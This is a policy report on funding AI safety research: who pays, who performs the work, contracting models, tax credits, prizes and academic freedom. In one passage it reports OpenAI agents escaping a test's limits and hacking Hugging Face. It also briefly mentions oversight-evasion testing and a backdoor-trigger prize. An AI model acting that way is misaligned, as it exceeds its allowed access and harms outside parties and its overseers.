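# Who should carry out publicly funded AI safety research: cost, accountability and academic freedom when the state works with companies

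## Who pays for AI safety research, who does it and who controls it

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Researchers test models for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks. They also work on alignment, which means getting a system to behave as its makers intend, and on limiting the damage when alignment fails. Much of this work needs the most capable models and the computers that run them. Most of both belong to a few companies, called frontier developers, of which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known.

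Britain set up the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), in November 2023. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government argued that developers' own safety research had no common standard of quality or consistency, and that only governments could run tests related to national security, because such tests need very sensitive knowledge.

A government can fund AI safety research without carrying it out itself. It can pay a company, put money into a fund alongside companies and charities, or found an institute with them. Supporters expect these mixed arrangements to cost the public less, and to be easier to hold to account, than research that is all public or all private. Critics expect interested parties, whether companies or ministers, to decide who does the research, what questions the researchers ask and what they may publish.

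### Funders and performers

The funder is the body that pays for research, and the performer is the body whose staff carry it out. Statisticians have long distinguished between the two. Under the OECD's *Frascati Manual*, the international standard for research statistics, countries record research spending both by who did the work and by where the money came from.

In July 2026, several OpenAI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. OpenAI invited two outside organisations to investigate. One was Redwood Research, a nonprofit running on a $36m grant from the charitable funder Coefficient Giving, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. A charity therefore paid for work done by a nonprofit's staff on systems owned by the company that had chosen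 the investigators.

Companies also fund outside researchers directly. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), the developer Thinking Machines Lab offered up to $50,000 in credits for its model-training service to people doing safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Most other combinations of funder and researcher also exist.

| Who pays | Who does the work | Example |
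|---|---|---|
| Public | Public | AISI's own staff testing a model |
| Public | Private | A government contract with a firm |
| Charitable | Charitable | Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood Research |
| Private | Private | A frontier developer's in-house safety team |
| Private | Mixed | Thinking Machines Lab's credits for outside researchers |
| Mixed | Mixed | An institute that a state, a university and a company set up together |

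Mixed provision, also called hybrid provision, means publicly funded work that private bodies do wholly or partly. The Redwood investigation is not an example because it received no public money.

### Who holds which rights

Whoever pays, somebody has to decide whom to hire, what the researchers may see, who owns an invention and when results are published. A contract settles some of this in advance but cannot settle everything, especially in research, where nobody knows the results yet. Economists call the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open "residual control". Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, who developed the idea in the 1980s, argued that this right belongs to the owner of the asset, who decides whatever the contract does not cover.

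When the government contracts with a firm, it specifies what it wants, pays by milestone or on delivery, and can usually cancel. The firm hires and directs the staff, and it keeps control of its models and computers except where the contract says otherwise. Publication depends on the clause the two sides negotiate. With a grant, the funder chooses among proposals and checks how the recipient spent the money, but the recipient designs the work and normally publishes it. The UK government, for example, put £5m into AISI's Challenge Fund for grants of up to £200,000 per project on open questions in AI security.

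In a cooperative research agreement, staff from two organisations work on the same project. In the United States, a federal laboratory can contribute people, equipment and facilities but may not pay its partner, while the partner can also contribute money. The two sides agree on patent rights in advance, and each keeps authority over its own staff. The laboratory may withhold commercially valuable results for up to five years, a long time in a field where state AI safety institutes have existed for only three.

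A pooled fund combines money or computing from governments, companies and charities in one grant programme, as AISI's Alignment Project does. Contributors give up the right to choose individual grantees, and a panel or lead funder chooses for all of them. The researchers remain employed by their universities or nonprofits. How much influence a contributor keeps depends on the fund's rules, such as whether contributors can sit on the panel or withdraw support partway through.

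A joint institute is a research body that the partners found or govern together, usually with its own director and budget. If it has a board, the board holds much of the residual control, and the division of seats can matter more than the division of costs. AI safety has few institutes of this kind. In a neighbouring field, the US National Science Foundation and the Simons Foundation, a charity, agreed in 2024 to put $20m into each of two institutes, led by universities in Texas and Illinois, that apply AI to astronomy.

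Britain mainly chose a state institute with access agreements, which set the terms on which a company lets outsiders test its models or see its records. The government pays and its own staff do the research, so no public money has to go to a company. This is formally public provision, but the institute cannot do much of its work without access that only the companies can grant. In September 2026 the British system still relied on voluntary commitments from frontier developers. In an open letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), the chair of the science committee asked the AI minister whether those commitments were still sufficient.

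### The AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the largest test of that model so far, and people cite it in almost every argument about who should do this research. It says it is designed like a startup in government, and reports more than 100 technical staff and priority access to a public computing programme worth over £1.5bn. Its researchers test leading models before and after release. Among other things, they examine how much a model can help with a cyberattack, how well its safeguards hold, and whether it can evade human oversight. They also work on remedies, and the institute can mobilise more than £15m in grants for outside teams.

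Many of the AI Security Institute's staff have worked at AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. In December 2025 the institute announced a deeper partnership with Google DeepMind, whose models it also has reason to test.

AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when Andy Burnham became prime minister and abolished the three-year-old department (Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*). Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, responsibility for AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, whose core functions now sit with No. 10 in a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

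The institute was close to the prime minister even before the move. Jade Leung, who had led the governance team at OpenAI, was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She left both full-time posts at the end of September and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

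This closeness helps AISI's findings reach the head of government. On 30 November Burnham quoted to a parliamentary committee from a letter in which AISI warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. The institute added that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Few research bodies have such direct access to a head of government or can be reorganised so directly by one.

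### How much money there is

AISI puts its funding at £66m a financial year. Its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets about $10m, roughly an eighth as much, as the Associated Press reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Other state institutes also have small budgets. Canada has promised its institute C$50m over five years, Australia A$29.9m over four, and Singapore S$10m a year.

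These sums are a poor guide to total public spending because they include institutes' policy staff and administration but leave out ordinary science grants to universities. The US National Science Foundation, for example, gives its AI research institutes up to $20m each over five years. Some study trustworthy AI and others study farming or education, and the programme's totals do not show how much goes to safety.

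Charities spend more than AISI. Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, maintains the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which covers 13 funders. As of 1 November, its figures add up to about $570m for 2025 and about $1.85bn expected for 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for $409m of the 2025 total and $1bn of the 2026 total. Even the 2025 total is around seven times AISI's yearly budget.

Both sums are rough estimates. Manifund warns that many entries are best guesses and that some money is counted twice, once when a large funder gives it to a smaller one and again when the smaller one passes it on. Coefficient's $1bn is its allocation for catastrophic risks in general, so some of it may go to dangers other than AI. Conversely, Coefficient's public database omits some large AI grants, including one of $160m. The OpenAI Foundation is listed at $250m for 2026, but by November it had not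 published the list of grants that it said in June it was finalising. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimated one funder's 2026 giving by doubling its growth over the first half of the year, and the November edition gives a much lower figure. The steep rise between 2025 and 2026 looks real, but the estimate of its size could easily be wrong by hundreds of millions of dollars.

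Charitable money isn't always independent of the industry either. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40bn a year to American giving across all causes if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Stan infers that independent scrutiny of these companies is coming to depend on their valuations. Some funders guard against this. The Astralis Foundation, for example, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

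There is no good public total for what companies spend on AI safety research, partly because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more useful. Ilya Sutskever's company Safe Superintelligence has raised a reported $8bn, according to Singh (2026) in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* It aims to advance capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the $8bn to count as safety spending. The same problem applies to the in-house teams of the frontier developers. Any figure for the private share of safety research is therefore a guess, though the companies' control over models and computing is not in doubt.

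### The two promised gains

The cost argument for working with companies is that frontier developers already have the models, computers and engineers. A state that started from nothing would have to buy or build all of these, whereas a state that works with a company pays only for what the company would not have done anyway. If partners also contribute money, each public pound supports more research. Universities are not an easy alternative. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) argues that they cannot compete with private firms at the cutting edge because of the data, computing and talent now required.

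The other promised gain is accountability, which Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined in 2007. An actor is accountable to a forum when the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. People often use the word more loosely, to mean little more than openness. A company that publishes a safety report has explained itself, but that alone does not make it accountable in Bovens's sense, because there may be nobody with the standing to question the report or act on a bad answer.

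Supporters of state partnerships with companies say that public money can provide the missing accountability. A company that takes it accepts written terms and an auditor, and can lose the funding. A purely private laboratory answers mainly to its owners, while a purely public one answers mainly to the ministers who set its budget.

The September letter from Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, also concerned the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, much of it on AI. ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to keep his ARIA post, which Onwurah called a clear conflict of interest. She asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, what assessment the government had made before agreeing to this. She set a deadline of 18 September for the reply and said she would publish it.

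The duty to explain, the questions and the public judgement are all present. The consequences are weaker, because a committee can embarrass a minister but cannot dismiss one. Onwurah asked the minister, not Anthropic, about Clifford's new job.

### Academic freedom and who has it

Critics fear that researchers in these arrangements will lose academic freedom, the protected right to choose questions, publish findings and speak out without losing their jobs. The standard American text on academic freedom is the 1940 statement agreed between the American Association of University Professors and the Association of American Colleges. It entitles teachers to full freedom in research and in publishing the results, so long as they perform their other duties adequately. It also protects this freedom through tenure, which means that after a probationary period a university may dismiss a professor only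 for adequate cause or in a genuine financial emergency. Professors who do paid outside research need an understanding with the university.

UNESCO's member states adopted a broader text in 1997, a recommendation on the status of higher-education teaching personnel. It also covers research and publication, and adds the freedom to criticise one's own institution and freedom from censorship by it. Unlike a treaty, it is not legally binding on states.

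Both texts grant academic freedom only to people who hold posts in higher education, even if others do equally scholarly research. An AISI scientist works under the Civil Service Code, which forbids releasing official information without authority. A company researcher works under an employment contract, usually with confidentiality terms, and the employer decides what to publish. Either employer may give researchers wide latitude, and many company researchers publish often, but the employer can change that policy. Whistleblowing laws protect only the reporting of certain kinds of wrongdoing.

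University staff do not all have the same protection in practice. A researcher on a two-year contract may publish freely and then not have the contract renewed. Many sponsors ask for pre-publication review, which is the right to see, delay or change results before they appear. Even a tenured professor who agrees to this in return for access to a company's model gives up some academic freedom for the length of the project, regardless of who pays the professor's salary.

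## The case for paying companies to do the research

Supporters of paying companies argue that the companies are already well equipped to do the research. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, written for the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel writes that leading developers have "the financial means, technical expertise, and most access to the cutting-edge". A developer's own staff can study a model during training and change the training if they find a fault, while an outside team can work only with what the company agrees to show it.

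Outsiders lack information as well as access to models. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that "much of the best information" about how far companies have automated their own research "remains inside company walls." They recommend that companies disclose more, which would cost taxpayers little. Anyone who wants to pay for research inside companies therefore has to show that disclosure would not be enough.

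Computing power is just as unevenly spread. Groups without industrial-scale computing power may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about the most capable systems, according to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026). Chesterman and Loy report that the US federal government allocated $1.5bn to non-defence academic research on AI, about as much as Google spent on DeepMind.

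The companies also employ people who think about the largest risks. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), every participant from a frontier company was actively considering what happens when AI automates AI research, and reported that their company discussed it regularly. Academics had often given it little thought, and according to one comment in the interviews, people who raised it in an academic setting could lose their funding. But the company researchers worked amid massive commercial incentives, so the interviews are better evidence of who is thinking about the question than of who would report a bad result.

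Speed is another argument for paying companies to do the research. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) report in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* that Anthropic's models improved performance on an open problem in AI safety by 97%, while two human researchers given a similar five to seven days improved it by 23%. The company with the newest model and the most chips can start using automated researchers first.

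Early results may also be worth more. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a period of rapid progress in which safety knowledge lowers every later risk, so knowledge gained at the start helps throughout. In Gan's main scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 75% if nothing changes. Giving safety a larger, constant share of computing lowers it to about 58%, and concentrating the safety work early lowers it to 51% at the same cost to customers. Because the 75% is an assumption, the difference between the two schedules matters more than either result. That difference is a reason to fund whoever can start soonest, which usually means the companies, although AISI also grew quickly.

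### Why rich companies would need public money

Frontier developers can afford safety research, so the case for subsidizing it rests on its benefits to others. Competitors can copy a published safety method for free, and most of the cost comes before anyone knows whether the method works. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) infers from this that companies probably do too little exploratory safety research, and calls public grants essential. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimate in *Racing to Safety* that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times as much on capabilities as on safety.

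OpenAI is the usual example. In 2023 it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a team working on aligning superintelligent AI. According to *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026), the team received 1% to 2%. OpenAI disbanded the team in less than a year. Jan Leike, who co-led it, wrote when he resigned, "Sometimes we were struggling for compute."

Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, concludes that AI companies already have enough money and that a subsidy should change where they assign their next team of engineers or cluster of chips. The precedent is the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases. Those companies were not short of money either, and regulators approved hundreds of drugs for rare diseases over the following decades.

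Getting a company to shift computing to safety research could be expensive. Gan notes that Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, fungible pool" and states that demand has historically exceeded capacity. Computing used for safety research is then unavailable for serving customers or training the next model. A company will weigh a subsidy against the income it would lose, which may be much larger than the cost of running the chips.

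### Tax credits, guaranteed markets and prizes

The most detailed plan for a subsidy is Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025). It would give US developers a 25% tax credit for research in eight areas, from alignment to data privacy. To qualify, a company would have to spend more than in the previous year, publish its findings (with redactions for security) and maintain a public policy on managing its models' risks. The credit would expire after ten years. In March 2025 the group began urging Republicans in Congress to put it into a budget bill (Axios, *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation*, 2025).

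The value of a tax incentive depends heavily on how it is drafted. Haykel imagines a developer that earns $1bn before tax and spends $40m on qualifying research. Haykel treats a quarter of that spending, $10m, as income on which the company pays no tax. At the US federal corporate rate of 21%, that exemption is worth $2.1m, or about 5% of the research spending. An ordinary 25% credit would take the full $10m off the tax bill.

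The example also applies the 25% credit to all $40m, although the company only has to spend more than it did the year before. If it spent $39m that year, an ordinary credit would cost the public $10m in return for $1m of additional research. Paying the credit only on the increase would cost $250,000 but give the company much less reason to take part.

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, whose plan is broader, write: "Tax incentives can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable." They would also give tax relief to customers who buy secure AI products, and fund public work on AI safety by taking back tax benefits from unsafe developers. Arbel adds a presidential medal for safety research and preferential treatment in government purchasing, inspired by the US programme that bought Covid vaccines in advance. Arbel thinks a Congress reluctant to restrict American companies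 might still agree to reward them.

Every such scheme has to separate safety research from ordinary product development, and Arbel calls this difficulty the most serious objection to research subsidies. The reply is that companies already have all the incentive they need to invest in capabilities, so it would be irrational for them to set up elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy. That is a reasonable answer to the worry about diversion, but it is weaker against relabelling, where a company claims the subsidy for work it would have done anyway, because relabelling requires no elaborate scheme. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists measurement problems and leakage among the pitfalls of AI tax policy generally.

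With a prize, the government pays only for success. The AI Grand Challenges Act, a US bill, would have the National Science Foundation award prizes of at least $1m. It was introduced in 2024, failed to advance and has since returned to Congress. Most of the prize topics are uses of AI in fields such as health and energy, but they also include explaining how AI systems reach their outputs, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers take another shot at NSF-run prizes*. Fist and colleagues want AISI's American counterpart to run charity-funded prizes for technology that lets rivals check whether each is keeping to an AI agreement.

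### A model of contracting out

Whether any of these payments is good value depends on what the company does in situations the terms don't cover. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models this problem and applies the model mainly to prisons.

In the model, a government wants a service and agrees a price for a basic version of it. The manager who runs the service can then put effort e into cutting costs, which saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e). The manager can also put effort i into raising quality, which adds β(i) after deducting the cost of providing the improvement. Each unit of effort costs the manager one unit of money. The government and the manager can both see the results, but neither can prove them in court, so the contract cannot fix e or i. The loss b(e) therefore falls on unmeasured quality, the part of a service's value that a contract cannot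 specify and a court cannot verify.

Society's total gain from the manager's effort is c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i. It is largest when the last unit of each kind of effort adds exactly one unit to the gain before effort is subtracted. In the conditions below, a prime marks the gain or loss from a little more effort, so c′ is the extra saving.

In the first case, a private contractor owns the facility. Ownership gives the contractor residual control, so it can cut costs without the government's approval and keep the whole saving, while the government bears the loss of quality, b. To be paid for an improvement, the contractor has to bargain with the government, and the model assumes they split the gain, β, equally. The contractor therefore ignores b when cutting costs and counts only half of β when deciding how much effort to put into quality.

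If the government owns the facility, the manager is an employee and needs approval for any change. The two sides then bargain over the saving minus the damage, b, so the manager has to take the damage into account. But the manager's bargaining position is weaker, because the government could hire somebody else and still use part of the idea. Only a share of the gain, λ (lambda), depends on the original manager, who gets half of that share, or λ/2 of the gain.

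| | Effort on cutting costs | Effort on raising quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′ − b′ = 1 | β′ = 1 |
| Private contractor | c′ = 1 | β′/2 = 1 |
| Public employee | (λ/2)(c′ − b′) = 1 | (λ/2)β′ = 1 |

In this model, the contractor cuts costs too much and does too little to improve quality, while the public employee does too little of both. Private provision always costs less, but its quality can be higher or lower than that of public provision. The model takes the service as given and doesn't cover who comes up with research ideas, which economists have analysed separately in terms of creative control.

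### A worked example

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Let c = 4√e, β = 4√i and λ = 1/2. Let b = θc, where θ (theta) is the value of the quality lost for each pound saved. This simplifies the original model, in which each further unit of cost-cutting effort does at least as much damage as the one before.

The contractor's conditions give e = 4 and i = 1 for any θ. The public employee's effort on quality is always 0.25, and their effort on cutting costs falls as θ rises.

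| | Private, θ = 0.25 | Public, θ = 0.25 | Private, θ = 0.75 | Public, θ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost saved | 8 | 1.50 | 8 | 0.50 |
| Quality lost through cost-cutting | 2 | 0.38 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Quality gained | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost of effort | 5 | 0.39 | 5 | 0.27 |
| Net surplus | 5 | 2.73 | 1 | 1.86 |

When cost-cutting does little damage (θ = 0.25), the contractor is cheaper and delivers slightly better quality. When it does a lot of damage (θ = 0.75), the contractor is still cheaper, but quality falls below the basic version and the public employee produces the larger surplus. The surplus ranking switches near θ = 0.63, while the contractor's quality falls below the public employee's at a much lower value, about θ = 0.30. Between those two values, the contractor provides a worse service, but the savings outweigh the loss in quality.

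The result also depends on how replaceable public staff are. If λ is 1, meaning that none of the gain can be achieved without the person who had the idea, the switch comes at θ = 0.33. Senior safety researchers are hard to replace, but this would favour public provision only if they could bargain for a share of what they create, and civil service pay scales leave little room for that.

Nobody has measured θ for AI safety research. Any figures for savings from contracting out are about c, but θ depends on damage that does not appear in any accounts.

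### What a contract for safety research can specify

Hart and colleagues thought that private companies should make weapons and governments should probably run prisons. A government can test whether a weapon performs as specified, and new ideas in weapons design are very valuable. A prison contract can set the number of meals and hours of training, but not how good the guards are or exactly when they should use force. ESMOR ran an immigration detention centre in New Jersey under a contract that allowed it to hire people who had guarded goods in warehouses. When a riot broke out there in 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

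Some AI safety research is like weapons procurement in that the sponsor can specify what it wants. In *AI safety prizes*, OscarD (2026) ranks hardware for checking how data centres use their chips first among goals suited to a prize, because the sponsor can describe the device in technical detail. Finding a planted fault is also easy to judge, because the sponsor already knows the answer. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, for example, offered $50,000 for working out the hidden trigger in a model they had tampered with. OscarD doubts that anyone could describe a solution to alignment as precisely. A bad description would encourage researchers to satisfy its wording without achieving its purpose.

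Searching thoroughly for faults in one's own product is closer to the prison guards' work. A contract can require a company to run a thousand tests before releasing a model, but it cannot require a tester who sees one strange answer to spend two weeks finding out why. If the final report lists no serious faults, the reader cannot tell whether the team searched thoroughly or stopped early.

OpenAI reportedly rushed the safety tests of GPT-4o in 2024 to keep its lead in the market. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an internal analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded the company's own limits for harmful persuasion. A contract that only required testing before release would not have prevented this.

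Safety research is in one respect a harder case than the model allows for. Hart and colleagues assume that the government can see a fall in quality, even if it cannot prove it to a court. But a government that pays a company to look for faults may not notice poor work until somebody else finds a fault the company missed. In that case it cannot tell good work from poor work, so it has no reason to complain and cannot offer more money for good work.

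### Other buyers and other stakes

The model has a single buyer. A prison operator can sell only to the state, but safety research has other customers. Charities already spend more on it than AISI does. Companies will pay for an AI model that doesn't leak their data, and a developer can make safety part of its brand. Arbel cites Volvo, which let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt in 1959 and built a worldwide reputation partly on safety. A developer with customers like these loses something if its safety work is shoddy, even when its government contract contains no penalty.

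But customers reward only the safety they can observe. Hart and colleagues note that patients often cannot tell whether a hospital has skimped on treatment, so they don't leave a bad one. Buyers of AI have a similar problem when a fault is rare or well hidden. They also have little reason to pay for protection against disasters that would mostly harm other people, and the case for public money is strongest for these risks.

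The model's contractor also cares only about its payment and its costs. A frontier developer that tests its own AI model has a large stake in the result, because a serious fault can delay a launch. Despite their public statements about safety, the developers are "private companies with an incentive to beat out competitors", according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). In a Future of Life report covered by Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), outside reviewers graded nine companies. The weakest category was existential safety, which concerns threats to humanity's survival. The grades relied largely on public documents and four companies did not answer the survey, so a low mark may partly reflect secrecy.

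This second interest can greatly weaken the company's incentive to look for faults. Suppose, in the model, that a finding worth £1 to the public costs the company 50p in delayed sales. That leaves 50p for the two sides to share. After an equal split and compensation for the lost sales, the company is 25p better off, compared with 50p if it had lost no sales. Its incentive is now as weak as the public employee's in the worked example. If the finding costs the company more than it is worth to the government, the company has no reason to look.

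Other findings are good for business. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes the model easier to sell, and the company would probably have paid for that work itself. A company that can choose its own safety projects therefore has reason to prefer those that improve its product over those that might delay it. A subsidy that funds all safety research on the same terms does not change that preference.

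### Can better contracts solve the problem?

Supporters of contracting reply that these are faults of a simple contract, and that governments can write better ones. Competition is the obvious remedy, because a supplier that lowers quality to cut costs must accept lower prices if customers can judge quality and go elsewhere. Hart and colleagues show that private provision can be best for society under these conditions. A government could have several companies and nonprofits work on the same general method, such as a way of monitoring AI agents, and give more work to those that do well. It cannot use competition in this way for tests of a company's unreleased model, because only the owner can provide access.

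Competition for the contract can lower quality further. ESMOR won its detention contract by bidding well below a rival, partly because it assumed lower staff wages. Similarly, an AI company that offers the lowest price for an evaluation may be planning to do it less thoroughly than its rivals would.

Repeat contracts give a company a reason to protect its reputation, but only if the government eventually discovers poor work and future contracts are worth more than the company gains by hiding a fault. A $10m research contract would matter little to a frontier developer about to launch its main product. Public testers such as AISI could help discover poor work by checking the same models independently, but the government would then have to pay for public research as well as the contract, losing some of the expected saving.

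Cost sharing deals more directly with excessive cost-cutting. If the government reimburses part of the company's costs, the company keeps only part of anything it saves. In the worked example with θ = 0.75, reimbursing a quarter of the costs (but not the manager's effort) raises the private surplus from 1 to 2.25, above the public figure of 1.86. Reimbursing three quarters raises it to 3.25, against a theoretical maximum of 4.25. On these numbers, a fairly modest change in the contract reverses the case for public provision.

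Hart and colleagues rule out cost sharing by assuming that nobody can verify the costs. That assumption is too strict for research, since an auditor can check salaries and hours of computing. But they also point out that American private hospitals, which insurers and governments historically paid according to their costs, proved extremely expensive. An AI company could also charge ordinary product development to the safety budget, and an auditor might be unable to tell what the hours were used for.

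*How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes requiring companies to set aside computing for safety research, perhaps 5% at first and 25% later, and to publish nearly all the resulting code and findings. Regulators would then need a less precise distinction between safety and capability research, because a company that used the reserved computing to improve its products would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

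A government could attach the same condition to a subsidy, and the proposed 25% tax credit already requires companies to publish their findings. But the AI Futures Project acknowledges that a company facing strict publication rules may keep its best code and algorithms out of the experiments. The public would then be paying for research that makes little use of the company's frontier models.

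## The case for universities and public bodies

A government may restrict an AI model if researchers find that it is dangerous, and the developer would then lose money. Supporters of universities and public laboratories argue that the developer should therefore not control the research. They also argue that early research needs people who are free to follow questions that look unpromising.

*Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), by four leaders of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, argues that universities can put openness first because they "are not structured primarily around shareholder return". Mathematicians make a similar case in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which asks funders to support laboratories for automated mathematics that are "administratively and financially independent from industry". The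 declaration warns that researchers could choose problems because AI can handle them, even when experts think other problems matter more.

US federal spending on research and development fell from 1.86% of GDP in 1964 to 0.63% in 2022, by which time private funders supplied more than 70% of the national total, as Varma (2026) notes in *Corporate Influence as the Modern 'Thought Police' of AI Research*. Varma, who works on technology and governance, argues that curiosity-driven research is giving way to work that is politically safe or commercially useful.

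### When the industry under study holds the data

People who study social media or AI often depend on the companies for their data, whereas climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without asking an oil company. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, point out that the industry that regulation might restrain controls the evidence and supplies much of the research money. Meta reported spending $43.8bn on research and development in 2024, while US federal grants for studying misinformation and disinformation came to $267m over the four years of the Biden administration. Most of Meta's budget goes on other things, but 1% of it would exceed the four-year federal total.

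Companies are often the first to discover that their products do harm, and their research can be excellent. In the late 1970s, Exxon's scientists accurately forecast global warming, but the company chose not to disclose their findings. Independent researchers then had to establish the facts again, which took decades.

A company can also influence research that outsiders carry out. Meta worked with academics on a study of its platforms' effects on the 2020 US election. The academics chose their own team, within limits, but every experimental design needed Meta's approval, and the study's independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". During the study, Meta also took 63 temporary measures against harmful content, so the platform the researchers measured had less of it than usual. The researchers did not know to mention these measures when they published.

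Statistical choices can matter as much as study design. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a Meta study that used a fairly weak standard of evidence for benefits to users' well-being, while the election studies used a stricter one. In one election study, votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6% among people who left the platform. The result was significant by the usual test, but not after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. Such corrections are good practice, so the contrast does not prove bad faith, but it does show why it matters who sets the standard.

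A company can bias research without corrupting any scientists. Suppose honest scientists use different methods, some of which tend to make a product look safe. The company funds the scientists who use those methods, without interfering in their work. They publish more, win promotion and become editors and reviewers, and their methods spread. Philosophers of science call this "industrial selection". It happened in heart medicine, where drug companies funded scientists whose methods tended to find anti-arrhythmic drugs safe and effective.

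Most of this evidence comes from social media, tobacco, drugs and fossil fuels. Some of it comes from leaks, which can show that a company suppressed research but not how often companies do so. Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect AI companies to behave similarly, and the incentives are similar. But they reject an absolute firewall between industry and universities, because academics would lose data they cannot get elsewhere. They prefer laws that require companies to share data, and independent boards that decide which researchers get it.

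### A model of freedom and direction

A conflict of interest is a reason not to let the company do the research, but a state laboratory could meet that concern as well as a university. The usual economic case for public funding is that research benefits people who do not pay for it. This justifies a subsidy but does not explain why the money should go to a different kind of organisation. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, offer an explanation based on who decides what a scientist works on.

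In their model, a scientist takes over an idea from an earlier stage of research. The scientist can follow a practical strategy, which moves the idea forward with probability p, or an alternative strategy, which does not move it forward. The scientist will prefer the practical strategy with probability α, but nobody knows which one the scientist prefers until the scientist has studied the idea. A scientist who has to follow the less attractive strategy suffers a disutility of z, measured in money. R is what the scientist could earn in another profession.

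A university promises to let the scientist choose the strategy. It pays R, and the idea advances with probability αp. A company cannot credibly make the same promise, because once the scientist has joined, the owner can insist on the practical strategy, for instance by buying equipment that suits no other kind of work. Scientists foresee this and ask for R + (1 − α)z. In return, the idea advances with the full probability p.

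If success is worth V, the expected gains are:

- Company: pV − R − (1 − α)z
- University: αpV − R

Subtracting the second from the first gives (1 − α)(pV − z). R cancels because both employers pay it. The company's authority matters only when the scientist would rather do something else, and in that case it adds pV and costs z. As long as the scientist might prefer the alternative, the company does better only when pV is greater than z.

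Suppose, with invented numbers, that R is £40,000, z is £100,000, α is 0.8 and p is 0.1. The university then pays £40,000 and the company pays £60,000.

| Value of success | Company's expected gain | University's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| £5m (late stage) | £440,000 | £360,000 |
| £1m | £40,000 | £40,000 |
| £550,000 (early stage) | −£5,000 | £4,000 |

At the late stage, the company's ability to keep the scientist on the task is worth far more than the extra salary. At the early stage, the project would lose money for the company but would still be just worthwhile for the university.

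### Projects with many stages

Most research takes several steps, and in the model only the last one produces anything to sell. Success at an earlier step is worth as much as the chance to attempt the next one. That value rises as the project nears its end, so a project should start in a university and at some point move to a company, never the reverse. This holds even if a later step is very hard, because its difficulty lowers the value of all the steps before it.

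Aghion and colleagues illustrate this with a drug that will be worth $10bn if ten stages of research all succeed. At the tenth stage, salaries hardly matter compared with $10bn, and the priority is to have every available scientist on the task. At the first stage, the chance that the other nine will all succeed may be only one in a thousand, so success at that stage is worth about $10m. If a company scientist costs $200,000 a year and an academic $100,000, the university may be the better place for this early work, even though some academics will choose to work on something else.

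In this example, the university has the advantage only when research is very unlikely to succeed. The company's authority raises the chance of success by (1 − α)p. Since success is worth $10m, an increase of more than one percentage point justifies the extra $100,000 in salary for one scientist working for a year. If there is an even chance that the academic would choose the practical strategy anyway, the university is the better choice only when the first stage has less than a 2% chance of success. Much ordinary university research is not that speculative.

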